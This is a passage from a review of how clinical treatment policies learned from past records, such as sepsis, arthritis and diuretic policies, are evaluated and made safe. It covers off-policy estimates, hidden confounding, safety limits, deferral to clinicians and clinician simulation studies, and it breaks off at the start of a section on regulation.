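They added a third tree for the first decision, which is often easier to predict, to their separate trees for switching and for the new treatment. In rheumatoid arthritis, the three trees scored 94.9 on the ranking scale, compared with 92.0 for a single tree and 91.8 for a neural network that read each patient's whole history. The extra trees did not help in sepsis, where staff adjust fluids and vasopressors continuously, so the choice does not divide neatly into staying and switching.

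The arthritis data came from 1,565 American patients starting their first biologic or similar targeted drug, with at least two years of follow-up and typically four decisions each. The reward at each decision was 10 minus the disease activity score at the next visit, where 10 is the score that separates low from moderate disease. The sepsis data covered the first 24 hours of care for 11,482 patients, divided into six four-hour windows. The reward was 100 for survival and minus 100 for death.

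The researchers split each dataset at random 50 times, each time building the policies on one part and testing them on the other. They compared policies that choose among the k most common actions with four reinforcement learning policies and with random treatment. Higher values are better, and the brackets contain the middle half of the 50 results:

| Policy | Arthritis: estimated value | Arthritis: effective sample | Sepsis: estimated value | Sepsis: effective sample |
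|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −1.1 (−1.2 to −1.0) | 779 | 71.6 (70.7 to 72.2) | 2,297 |
| Most common action (k = 1) | 0.7 (0.4 to 0.8) | 406 | 74.1 (66.8 to 82.9) | 64 |
| k = 2 | 0.0 (−0.2 to 0.2) | 566 | 74.6 (72.0 to 79.4) | 278 |
| k = 3 | −0.5 (−0.6 to −0.2) | 639 | 75.1 (73.7 to 76.6) | 629 |
| Q-learning | 0.0 (−4.2 to 3.7) | 3.0 | 86.0 (80.3 to 92.3) | 14.0 |
| Deep Q-learning | 0.0 (−4.3 to 3.0) | 5.3 | 89.3 (70.9 to 98.9) | 1.7 |
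| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −1.8 (−4.6 to 0.4) | 7.3 | 83.0 (76.3 to 88.2) | 19.3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −0.9 (−5.3 to 1.2) | 5.7 | 67.3 (34.4 to 85.2) | 6.5 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 (−4.8 to 5.1) | 1.3 | 97.9 (59.7 to 99.6) | 1.6 |

Random treatment has the highest value in both columns. Its sepsis value is high because an estimate that rests on one patient is 100 if that patient lived and minus 100 if not, and about 86% of the patients lived. Most such tests will therefore return a number near 100 whatever the policy. The paper calls its figures averages, but 97.9 must be closer to a median. A quarter of the results are at or below 59.7 and none are above 100, so the mean could not exceed about 90. The high sepsis values for three of the reinforcement learning policies are suspect for the same reason, since they rest on between 2 and 19 patients.

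In *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on public sepsis data. The algorithms' performance varied significantly with the evaluation measure and with how they set up the problem, and random policies sometimes beat the trained ones.

Matsson and colleagues' own policies have much better support, which is the paper's main achievement. But the abstract claims to demonstrate that such policies "can outperform current practice", and the sepsis results do not support that. They convert to 87.1% survival for the policy of taking the most common action and 85.8% for the clinicians, but with an effective sample of 64 patients, the 95% margin is about 8 percentage points either way. At k = 3, with 629 effective patients, the gain is 1.8 points, still within the margin of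 about 2.6. The bracketed ranges in the table look narrower because they contain only half of the results and because the 50 splits reuse the same patients.

The arthritis result is stronger. Always choosing the most common action improves the estimated disease score by 1.8 points per visit, and the effective sample is about half of the test patients. The gain shrinks steadily as k grows and the policy becomes more like current practice.

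Hidden context could still produce a gain of this size. The most common action is usually to stay on the current drug, and patients who stay are often doing well. Suppose 100 patients on a drug have the same recorded state. At the next visit, 90 of them will score 8 and the other 10, who are in more pain than the record shows, will score 25, whether or not they change drugs. Doctors keep 88 of the 90 on the drug, but only 2 of the 10. An evaluation of the policy "stay on the drug" uses only the patients who stayed (88 plus 2), and their average score is 8.4, compared with 9.7 for all 100. The policy appears to improve scores by 1.3 points even though it has no effect on them. The trees account for the recorded disease score, which should remove part of this bias, but a single branch can still group patients whose doctors had different reasons to switch.

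Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded factors may remain. Elsewhere in the paper they describe their finding more accurately, writing that they cannot guarantee better results than current practice. The arthritis finding is therefore a reason to run a trial.

They also tried choosing, among the k most common actions, the one with the best average outcome for similar patients. At k = 3, the estimates rose to 3.2 for arthritis and 85.3 for sepsis, but the effective sample sizes fell to 17 and 7. Even a small step from copying towards optimizing therefore left almost no data to support the estimates.

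### Opposite verdicts on one clone

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, evaluated a cloned policy with two methods and got contradictory results. They trained a small language model to reproduce clinicians' choices among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, then tested it on 500 patients from the Boston records. They scored death as −1 and survival as 1, discounted by 1% for each four-hour window before the end of the stay.

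One method, fitted Q evaluation, trains a separate model to predict the eventual outcome of each action, assuming that the policy under test makes the later decisions. It rated the clone slightly above the clinicians, at 0.583 against 0.567. The other, a doubly robust estimate, corrects those predictions with importance weights. It gave the clone −0.108 and the clinicians 0.667, which would mean that the clone's decisions caused many deaths. Its 95% interval for the clone ran from −0.367 to 1.411, although no policy can score above 1. Its estimate for random treatment was −1.498, which is lower than the score a policy would get if every patient died.

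The narrow intervals from fitted Q evaluation are no more trustworthy. About 15% of the test patients died, so the clinicians' real average, after discounting, was roughly 0.64. The method's interval for them was 0.553 to 0.581, which is too low. The bootstrap resamples the patients but keeps the fitted prediction model fixed, so the interval doesn't account for that model's error. Here that error is several times the difference between the clone and the clinicians.

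Pei and colleagues regard agreement between the two methods as more informative than either alone. The methods agreed on an extended system, in which a model trained on outcomes picks the best of eight treatments sampled from the clone. The doubly robust value was 0.881, against 0.667 for the clinicians, and fitted Q evaluation also favored the system. But a value of 0.881 would mean that at most about 6% of patients died instead of 15%, and better dosing of two treatments that doctors already use is unlikely to save that many people. The two methods probably share some errors, since the doubly robust estimate uses fitted Q evaluation's predictions and both assume that the state contains all the relevant context.

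At a hospital in Beijing, the researchers first adjusted the policies to keep them closer to what local clinicians did, which made the estimates more stable. Among 571 patients, the clone's advantage over clinicians was 0.033, with an interval from −0.055 to 0.146. A policy that chose vasopressor doses at random, adjusted in the same way, scored exactly as well as the clinicians. The test therefore could not distinguish clinicians from chance, and it cannot be used to certify the clone.

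*Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, a 2026 University of California thesis, reported similar results. Its cloned policy matched clinicians fairly accurately, but the estimated values varied widely, and the intervals for the cloned and reinforcement learning policies overlapped.

### A loop diuretic policy that mostly defers

Estimates are steadier when a policy seldom departs from what clinicians do. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, used reinforcement learning to decide each day whether a patient on oxygen should get a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys remove fluid. They trained the policy on admissions to a Michigan hospital between 2015 and 2018 and tested it on 6,805 admissions from 2019.

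The policy sorts patients into 60 states. In 36, where the choice appeared to make little difference, it leaves the decision to the clinician. In 22, it recommends what most clinicians did. It goes against the majority in only two states, where it always recommends the drug although clinicians gave it about a third of the time.

The estimated death rate was 5.7% under the policy, compared with 6.2% under clinicians, and the effective sample size was 3,168. The interval for the difference just included zero. Among the 2,152 admissions that passed through either of the two disputed states, the estimated death rate was 2.2% under the policy, compared with 3.8% under clinicians. The interval for that reduction was 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points, and the effective sample size was 550.

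Lee and colleagues then removed parts of their procedure to test how much the result depended on them. Without the rule that leaves unimportant decisions to clinicians, no policy reached an effective sample of 10% of the validation data, so they could not evaluate any. When they kept that rule but used a single split of the data and a single way of defining the states, the worst resulting policy had an estimated death rate of 7.5%, higher than the clinicians'. The hospital, patients and question stayed the same throughout, so this variation came from the choices made in developing the policy. The intervals do not include it because they are calculated for one finished policy.

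This is a careful study, and its policy is close enough to ordinary practice for the method to carry over to cloning. But checking the effective sample size guards only against chance error. Patients in the two disputed states were older and had mild kidney impairment. Lee and colleagues suggest this could explain why doctors hesitated to give the drug. If doctors withheld it from the frailest of these patients for reasons not in the record, the drug would look more protective than it is.

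### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Hidden context can make an off-policy evaluation of a clone wrong even when its weights and effective sample size look ideal. In the weak-heart example from the section on causal diagrams, clinicians saved 90 of 100 patients, and a clone that sampled treatments in the clinicians' proportions would save about 80. When that clone is evaluated on the clinicians' records, π equals π₀ for every recorded action, so every patient has a weight of 1 and the effective sample size is the full 100. The estimated survival is therefore 90%, and more data would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

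Researchers use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to erase an estimated benefit. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) measure that strength with a number, Γ. It is the largest factor by which the odds of receiving one treatment rather than another may differ between two patients who have identical records but differ in the hidden factor. If Γ is 1, the hidden factor has no effect on treatment. If Γ is 2 and one patient has a 50% chance of getting a drug, the other's chance can be at most 67%.

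In an invented example with one decision, 100 of 200 patients in the same state received drug A, and 80% of them survived. The other 100 received drug B, and 70% survived. Giving everyone drug A therefore appears to raise survival from 75% to 80%. But the B patients might have been less likely to survive on either drug. In the worst case for a given Γ, their odds of surviving on drug A would have been the odds observed in the A patients, 4 to 1, divided by Γ. The benefit disappears if the B patients would have had a 70% chance of surviving on drug A too, which is odds of 2.33 to 1, so the critical Γ is 4/2.33, or about 1.7.

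This is a weak hidden factor. It would be enough for doctors to give drug A to 53% of the patients who would survive on it and to 40% of those who would not. An estimated benefit that disappears once Γ exceeds 1.7 is therefore fragile. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the hidden factor can be as strongly associated with survival as the data permit.

Namkoong and colleagues tested their approach on a sepsis simulator. They compared two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start, and added an unrecorded factor, such as another illness, that affected only this first decision. Its strength was Γ = 5, so simulated clinicians gave antibiotics to 69% of patients with better prospects and 31% of the rest. With a simple worst-case bound, the antibiotic policy was shown to be better only up to Γ = 1.75, so a researcher relying on that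 bound would have dismissed a real benefit. With the researchers' tighter bound, it was shown to be better up to Γ = 5.6, just above the true strength. In real data the true strength is unknown, so the researchers recommend asking the doctors who made the decisions what range is plausible.

Confounding by comfort care would exceed any such range. In the invented lactate table, clinicians gave a vasopressor to 97% of patients who wanted full treatment and to none of those on comfort care, so no finite Γ describes the difference. Even if 5% of those on comfort care had received the drug, Γ would be about 550.

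Hidden context can also distort the results much more when it affects every decision instead of just one. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which treatment has no effect, and half of the patients do well because of a hidden factor that also makes treatment more likely. With Γ = 2, clinicians treat 59% of the patients with good prospects and 41% of the others at each decision. After ten decisions, among patients who were treated every time, those who do well outnumber the others by 32 to 1. Always treating would appear to give good outcomes in 97% of patients, and never treating in 3%. Confounding this strong at every step is possible in a long intensive care stay, since a patient's wishes or a weak heart can influence treatment all week. For such stays, a sensitivity analysis will usually show that the records cannot establish which policy is better.

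### What past records do not contain

Every method above needs records of patients who were treated much as the policy would have treated them. If a policy would withhold a vasopressor for 12 hours from someone whose blood pressure is 45, and clinicians did so only in comfort care, the records contain no comparable patients to reweight. A method such as fitted Q evaluation will still produce an estimate for that patient, but it is an extrapolation.

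Held-out records also contain the same faults as the training records, such as treatments paired with the blood pressure they produced, or the withdrawal of treatment that Ren and Liao designed their audit to detect.

The choice of outcome also limits what a test on past records can show. Gottesman and colleagues count deaths within 90 days of admission to intensive care, while Pei and colleagues use the outcome recorded at the end of the hospital stay. A patient who goes home and dies within those 90 days counts as a death in the first study but as a survivor in the second.

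Above all, these tests estimate what would happen if the policy chose the treatment, but most hospitals would show its advice to a doctor, who would then decide. Suppose following the policy in every case would prevent 2 deaths per 100 patients, and its advice differs from the doctor's plan for 20 of them. Doctors accept the advice for 10 of those 20. If the 10 include the patients it would save, the policy prevents both deaths. If doctors accept the advice only where both treatments would work equally well, it prevents none, and if they also accept its worst mistakes, it causes some. Past records cannot narrow this range, because the doctors in them had not seen the advice.

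## Safety limits and tests with clinicians

A policy that does well on past records can still recommend something dangerous, so developers also limit what it may recommend. They can forbid or penalize particular actions, keep the policy to actions with enough support in the records, or have it abstain and leave the decision to a clinician. Hospitals usually also count on the doctor reading the advice to notice when it is wrong.

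### Four dangerous decisions

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, analyzed the hazards of the AI Clinician, the reinforcement learning system for sepsis. They used a safety engineering method called AMLAS, in which developers work out how a system could cause harm, turn each hazard into a testable requirement, and adjust the model to meet it. With clinical experts, they defined four decisions that give far too little or far too much fluid or vasopressor. They then counted how often clinicians had made each one at 984,269 recorded decision points from the Boston database:

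| Dangerous decision | Points where it could arise | Points where clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid per hour, with a mean pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| The highest vasopressor dose, with a mean pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, with a mean pressure of 55 or less and a low central venous pressure | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
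| The highest fluid dose, with normal blood pressure, a high central venous pressure and over 10 litres of fluid already retained | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

Suppose a clone's state recorded only that the mean pressure was below 55. A policy that samples from the learned probabilities would leave 53.7% of these patients largely untreated, as clinicians did. A policy that always picks the most common action would probably leave all of them untreated, because clinicians who did treat used many different combinations of doses. The same could happen with excess fluid. Clinicians gave the highest dose at only 37.4% of the points in the last row, but if they divided the rest evenly among the four lower dose levels, each would account for less than 16%. A policy that always picks the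 most common action would then recommend the highest dose every time.

A more detailed state would change what the clone learns. Festor and colleagues trained models to predict when clinicians would make each dangerous decision. Clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients with low lactate, no sedation and less organ failure, so some of them may have tolerated a low reading in a patient who otherwise seemed well. A clone that had those measurements would learn to leave low pressure untreated in similar patients, which might be the right decision.

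Hidden context probably explains other cases. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose treatment was limited or withdrawn, but accept that some dying patients remained. They also mention patients with bleeding around the brain and narrowed arteries, for whom doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure abnormally high. Timing may also have raised the 53.7%, because patients whose pressure recovered quickly after treatment may no longer appear in the time windows with low pressure. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often clinicians made mistakes, but a clone would be trained to copy all 15,630 decisions.

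### Penalties and prohibitions

The researchers counted 21,489 points at which clinicians made at least one of the four dangerous decisions and 20,079 at which the original AI Clinician did, nearly 7% fewer. (The clinicians' counts in the table add up to 22,489, perhaps because some points fit two definitions or because one of the figures is a misprint.) The model did significantly better than clinicians in every scenario except the one with low central venous pressure. The statistical test treated every decision point as independent, although one patient can contribute many, so it overstates the certainty of these results.

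Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision. Survival and death were scored 200 points apart, so each penalty equaled about a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. The retrained model made 18,929 dangerous decisions, 12% fewer than clinicians did. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, partly because the new score includes the penalties.

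The retrained model still made 88% as many dangerous decisions as the clinicians. A penalty changes the recommendation only if it is larger than the advantage the model estimates for the dangerous action. If the data make leaving a patient untreated look 40 points better than treating, a 30-point penalty is not enough. The AI Clinician's coarse states may also have contributed to the remaining dangerous decisions, since a single state can include patients with pressures above and below 55.

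A prohibition can be stricter than a penalty, because software that checks each patient's actual measurements just before the tool displays its advice can block every action that meets one of the four definitions. It is also easier to add to a clone, since plain cloning has no reward from which to subtract a penalty. Suppose that at a pressure of 50 a clone gives a 54% probability to no treatment, 26% to fluid and 20% to a vasopressor. Blocking "no treatment" and rescaling the rest leaves 57% for fluid and 43% for a vasopressor. Deleting the untreated patients from the training data would have the same effect.

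Both methods also discard the cases in which clinicians were right to wait. The tool would now advise treatment for a patient on comfort care, so the rule needs an exception, which depends on information that may not be in the record. Another weakness is that the threshold is fixed, so the rule does nothing at a pressure of 56. Festor and colleagues note that medicine has no clear cut-off for low pressure, and they repeated their comparison over a range of values.

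Prohibitions also cover only hazards that somebody has thought of. Festor and colleagues list several hazards that their four rules leave out, including rapid infusions of fluid in patients with heart failure. A clone could give fluids to the 20 patients with weak hearts in the first section and still comply with all four rules.

### What formal verification proves

A developer may want to know how likely a policy with limits still is to put a patient in danger. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, calculated such probabilities exactly, but for a simplified model of sepsis. COOL-MC is software for probabilistic model checking, which follows every possible course of events in a model and adds up the probabilities. In the paper's small example, one treatment gives a 30% chance of immediate survival and a 70% chance of reaching a second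 state, from which 80% of patients survive. Overall survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%. The other treatment leads to the second state 40% of the time and to death otherwise, so 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% survive.

The main analysis used ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark with 716 patient states and 25 combinations of doses. Its probabilities come from about 17,000 patients in the Boston database. In this model, the best possible policy saves 87.5% of patients and the worst saves 63.3%. Under every policy, at least 52.7% of patients pass through a state of low blood pressure.

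Gross trained a neural network to imitate the best policy, then trained it further with reinforcement learning under a shield, a program that replaces any action not on an approved list with one that is. Here the list contained only the actions that were optimal in the model. The resulting network achieved the maximum survival of 87.5%.

Gross then disabled the network's inputs one at a time and recalculated survival. Survival fell most without the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, and a second method ranked this input as the most important in 93.4% of states. The network was choosing doses mainly from earlier doses. Ren and Liao suspected the same of MedDT, the model that treated less as lactate rose. But MedDT had imitated clinicians who knew things that weren't in the record, whereas Gross's network had imitated an ideal expert who used only the state. Copying earlier doses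 can therefore be a problem even without hidden context, and the problem wasn't visible in the survival figure. Gross warns that the network could fail wherever earlier doses and the patient's condition are linked differently than in the model.

These calculations are exact for the benchmark, but they apply to real patients only as far as the benchmark represents them accurately. If dying patients in the records went untreated, the model counts their deaths as a result of receiving no treatment. The 63.3% for the worst policy is not reassuring either, because the records contain few examples of the worst treatment a policy could choose. According to Gross, the benchmark's developers say that nobody should use it to guide medical practice. For a clone, the method is most useful for answering specific questions, such as how likely the policy is, at some point during a stay, to withhold a vasopressor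 from a patient with low blood pressure.

### Staying where the records have examples

Developers can allow only actions that clinicians have taken often enough in similar patients, instead of naming dangerous ones. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues did this in their second study of children on ECMO, which used reinforcement learning to adjust four settings of the circuit and ventilator. They sorted the recorded hours into 100 groups with similar measurements and counted how often clinicians had raised, lowered or kept each setting in each group. An action is supported if its count reaches a threshold of 5, 10 or 15. The policy gives the combined probability of the supported actions to the one with the best estimated result, while unsupported actions keep the probability they had under the clinicians.

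Suppose one group contains 60 hours, and clinicians left the oxygen flow alone in 50, raised it in 7 and lowered it in 3. With a threshold of 5, leaving it alone and raising it are both supported, with a combined probability of 95%. If the model estimates that raising the flow is better, the policy assigns all of that 95% to raising it, up from 12%. With a threshold of 10, only leaving the flow alone is supported, so the policy keeps the clinicians' proportions of 83%, 12% and 5%.

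In this example, seven recorded hours were enough to reverse the usual decision. All seven could have come from one child, because the method counts hours rather than children, and consecutive hours from one child tend to look alike. The study had 78 children with an average of 80 hours each, and each version of the policy learned from about two thirds of them, so a group averaged only about 40 hours. Requiring examples from several children would better test whether the data support a decision.

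The constraint kept the policy closer to clinicians' decisions. Without it, the policy learned by reinforcement learning differed from clinicians in 68% of hours, compared with 20% at a threshold of 5 and 9% at a threshold of 15. A cloned policy differed in 6%. The researchers estimated from past records that the constrained policies had better results than the clone and worse results than the unconstrained policy. They then combined estimated value and agreement with clinicians into a single score, and the threshold of 5 scored best. They describe the agreement part of the score as safety, but also state that agreement with past clinicians does not establish clinical safety.

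When the recorded data provide too little support, this policy uses the average of what clinicians did in similar recorded hours, which is itself a simple imitation of clinicians. If a group of similar hours contains only four, the average is based on those four. Handing the decision to the child's own clinician would be safer, because the clinician can see the child.

### When to hand over

A policy could abstain when the records contain too few similar patients, or when no action has a high enough probability. The second rule can fail badly when there is hidden context. Suppose the clone in the invented comfort-care example abstains whenever its top choice has a probability below 70%. It abstains for every patient with moderate lactate, where that probability is only 54%. At very high lactate, it has a 71% probability of withholding a vasopressor, so it recommends withholding one from the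 sickest patients. The more comfort-care patients there were in the records, the higher the probability it would assign to this wrong recommendation.

Researchers have also trained systems to decide when a human would do better, an approach called learning to defer. Such a system must be trained on patients' outcomes or expert-reviewed decisions, which give it a measure of whether it or the clinician was right. A plain clone is trained to treat whatever the clinician did as correct. By that standard the clinician never makes a mistake, so the system would learn to defer every time.

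Earlier methods for deciding when to hand over to a clinician treated each decision separately. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2023), in *Learning-to-Defer for Sequential Medical Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, instead estimate whether handing over now would lead to a better long-term outcome than waiting until the next decision. Their method can therefore hand over before a patient reaches a crisis. This matters because a doctor who takes over after the patient's blood pressure has collapsed has little time to work out why. In tests on simulated and real data, the method achieved a better balance between patients' estimated outcomes and the number of handovers. But it relies on a model of how patients respond to treatment, and context missing from past records can distort that model, as it distorts other estimates made from those records.

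A tool that abstains too often is useless, and doctors may stop looking at it. The acceptable rate of abstention depends on the task. The diuretic policy of Lee and colleagues made only one decision a day, so it could leave most states to clinicians and still help in the others.

### Do clinicians catch bad advice?

Every handover to a doctor, and every recommendation a doctor can ignore, relies on the doctor's judgment. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested that judgment in a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive care physicians saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw what they believed was an AI recommendation, and could then change the doses. The researchers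 had written all the recommendations, and each physician saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves.

The physicians also said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also counts cases where physicians would have let the doses through and asked for a senior opinion. A senior doctor would probably have stopped most of those doses, though nobody tested this.

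The test favored the physicians in several ways, so 83% is probably too optimistic for a clone. The physicians had no other patients waiting, and they knew that nobody had yet tried the system on patients in practice. The unsafe doses were also extreme, which the researchers acknowledge may have made them easier to catch. A clone's errors will often look more ordinary. For example, it might recommend another half-litre of fluid for a patient whose weak heart isn't in the record, which resembles what doctors do every day.

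A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, but the share should be far smaller in a hospital that uses a reasonably good tool. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors reacted as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe recommendations and about 287 of the 990 safe ones. Only about 3% of the recommendations they stopped would be unsafe. Doctors might object less often after finding that their objections were nearly always unnecessary, but the simulation was too short to show whether they would.

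Other people can also influence the decision. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and argued for letting the machine go ahead, and two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in. Junior physicians also asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so a tool meant for junior physicians is safer where a senior colleague is easy to reach.

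Explanations helped little. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyzed usable eye-tracking recordings from 19 of the physicians. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. The explanations beside it received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that such a small study could not distinguish from chance. In the main simulation paper, physicians did not go back to the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice, so most seem to have judged it from what they already knew.

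### Advice that shows what colleagues did

In the same group's earlier prescribing experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors working on a computer chose doses for patients taken from the Boston records. For some patients, they saw only the clinical data. For others, they also saw either a dose suggested by the AI Clinician, with or without an explanation, or a graph of the doses other doctors had given to patients in the same state. A cloned policy that reports its probabilities provides much the same information as that graph.

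Doctors' fluid doses differed from those chosen without help by an average of 70 ml per hour with the graph of colleagues' doses, 90 with the AI's suggestion, and 85 with the suggestion and an explanation. The differences were statistically significant with the AI's suggestion, explained or not, but not with the graph. This doesn't show that doctors would ignore a model that imitates clinicians, because the average differences were similar in size and the graph gave a range of doses while the AI gave only one. Colleagues' doses may also have been closer to what the doctors already planned, leaving less to change.

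Doses varied less between doctors when the recommended dose was lower than what doctors chose unaided, and more when it was higher. A hospital that introduces a clone to make treatment more uniform might therefore make it less uniform for some patients.

The experiment had no known correct dose, so it measured influence rather than harm. Some doctors have done much worse than those in the simulation when there was a right answer. In a study the paper cites, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin condition.

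Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger randomized experiment, *Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, which they are due to present in November 2026. They gave 228 critical care physicians six written cases and presented the AI's information in three ways. Physicians' decisions moved towards the AI's advice but did not change significantly in quality, which suggests that doctors can follow a tool without their patients benefiting.

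Physicians also adapted and improved poor advice more easily when the AI gave it directly and with fewer options. This finding is relevant to Matsson and colleagues' proposal to show doctors a short list of the most common treatments with their probabilities. Unlike a single recommendation, a list shows the doctor that practice varies, but if all the options are poor, the doctor may choose among them instead of looking for a better one. Developers could test both displays on cases where the clone is known to be wrong.

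### Indistinguishable from a clinician

University of Pennsylvania researchers plan to run a "Clinician Turing Test" of AVA, an AI system that advises on ventilated patients with sepsis and severe lung failure (Gazola, Bishop and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*). They plan to recruit 350 critical care clinicians from six American hospitals and show each of them nine written cases, each with a treatment plan. Each plan is randomly chosen to be either AVA's or the treatment the patient actually received. The main measure is how often participants identify the source correctly, and AVA passes if their accuracy is close enough to guessing. The team expected results in 2026.

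The researchers write that passing would give "a strong preclinical signal of safety and appropriateness". That claim is too strong for a clone, because a clone is trained to make its actions indistinguishable from clinicians', so one that had perfectly copied a harmful habit would pass. Written cases based on patients' records can also leave out the same context that is missing from the clone's state. If a case description doesn't mention a patient's weak heart, the participant can't notice that the treatment is wrong for that patient.

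The test could also miss rare but obvious dangers. Suppose 2% of a system's plans are so dangerous that every participant recognizes them as the system's, while the other 98% look exactly like clinicians' plans. Participants would correctly identify 51% of the system's plans and 50% of the clinicians' plans. Overall accuracy would be 50.5%, close enough to guessing to pass any reasonable margin, even though one in 50 of the system's plans could seriously harm a patient.

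Failing would be hard to interpret too, because participants might recognize a system that writes tidier plans or follows guidelines more closely than busy doctors do. Participants will also rate how safe and appropriate each plan seems, which is more useful. If they rated several of AVA's plans as dangerous, the developers would know which cases to examine, whether or not AVA passed. The method is cheap and puts no patient at risk, so it is a sensible way to find bad plans before a hospital tries the system.

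### From silent running to the bedside

Silent running uses live patient data but keeps the output from the treating team. The trial registry entry for Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes an earlier study of this kind, XP1. Researchers ran the AI Clinician on batches of patient data with names removed and showed the results to off-duty intensive care clinicians. They wanted to connect the software to live hospital records and check its safety in current British patients, because it had learned from patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The entry gives no results for XP1.

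Running a clone silently, with its advice hidden from the treating team, would show how often it receives incomplete data, abstains, or selects a forbidden action. The team's decisions can also serve as a comparison, because the advice didn't influence them. Off-duty reviewers can recognize an absurd dose, but like the model, they work from the record. They won't know that a patient looked grey or wanted only comfort care if nobody wrote it down.

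In XP2, Imperial College London plans to run the AI Clinician in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units. Only senior registrars, fellows and consultants will use it. The study excludes patients who are not to receive full active care, such as those who will not be given vasopressors, and patients whom doctors expect to die within 24 hours. These exclusions are a simple form of abstention, in which staff supply the missing context before the tool gives advice. They would also protect comfort-care patients from a clone, but would not correct what the clone had learned from old records of such patients.

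According to its registry entry, XP2 is not yet enrolling and has a planned total of 64 participants, including the doctors. It is a feasibility study, meant to prepare for a randomized trial at many hospitals. That trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 18%.

### Radiotherapy plans for real patients

The best evidence for imitation comes from a slower treatment decision, planning radiotherapy for prostate cancer. Specialists design each plan to give the tumor enough radiation while sparing the bladder and bowel. In *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment of patients with prostate cancer*, McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues (2021) generated plans with a model trained on earlier patients' plans. They compared these with human plans, first for 50 past patients and then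 for 50 patients about to be treated. Doctors judged both plans without knowing which was which, and in the second phase the patient received the plan the doctor chose.

Doctors found 89% of the model's plans acceptable and preferred them to the human plans in 72% of direct comparisons. Planning with the model took a median of 47 hours, compared with 118 for the usual process.

Doctors chose the model's plan in 83% of comparisons for past patients but in 61% for current ones. The share of acceptable plans fell less, from 92% to 86%, a difference small enough to be chance. The 83% and 61% are consistent with doctors choosing 38 of the 46 acceptable plans for past patients and 26 of the 43 for current ones. If those are the counts, the 95% interval for the fall is about 4 to 40 percentage points, and 26 of the 50 current patients received the model's plan. Doctors may look harder at a plan,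 or weigh its faults differently, when somebody will be treated with it. The physicians in the sepsis simulation, who treated a mannequin, might also respond differently with a real patient.

Radiotherapy planning avoids many of the problems that cloning has in intensive care. The scan and the outlines that doctors draw on it contain most of what a planner uses, so less context is hidden from the model. The model produces a complete plan before treatment starts, so its mistakes do not change the state it faces at its next decision. Staff can measure how much radiation each organ would receive and reject a bad plan without harming anyone. By contrast, a doctor treating septic shock has minutes to judge a dose, and nobody can calculate beforehand what it will do to the patient.

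Even here, the doctors' preferences are the main evidence of benefit. It would take years of follow-up to find out whether the model's plans control cancer as well as human plans, with no more damage to the bladder and bowel.

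## What regulators require

Two hypothetical products show how the rules apply. A vasopressor clone, trained on past intensive care records, uses a patient's last 24 hours of measurements to recommend a dose to the doctor. A triage clone uses the complaint, age and first vital signs of a patient arriving at an emergency department to suggest a triage level to the nurse. In both cases a clinician makes the final decision. In the United States, the first question is whether such software is a medical device. In the European Union it almost certainly is, so the main question is its risk class. The British government has agreed to rewrite its rules but has not yet done so.

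### When decision support is exempt in the United States

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Software that meets all four of the Act's criteria can be sold without review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that it issued on January 6 and corrected on January 29.

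The table applies them to the two clones and to a slower tool, Matsson and colleagues' proposed list of common arthritis treatments. The verdicts are inferences from the guidance, not rulings by the FDA.

| To be exempt, the software must | Vasopressor clone | Triage clone | Arthritis list |
|---|---|---|---|
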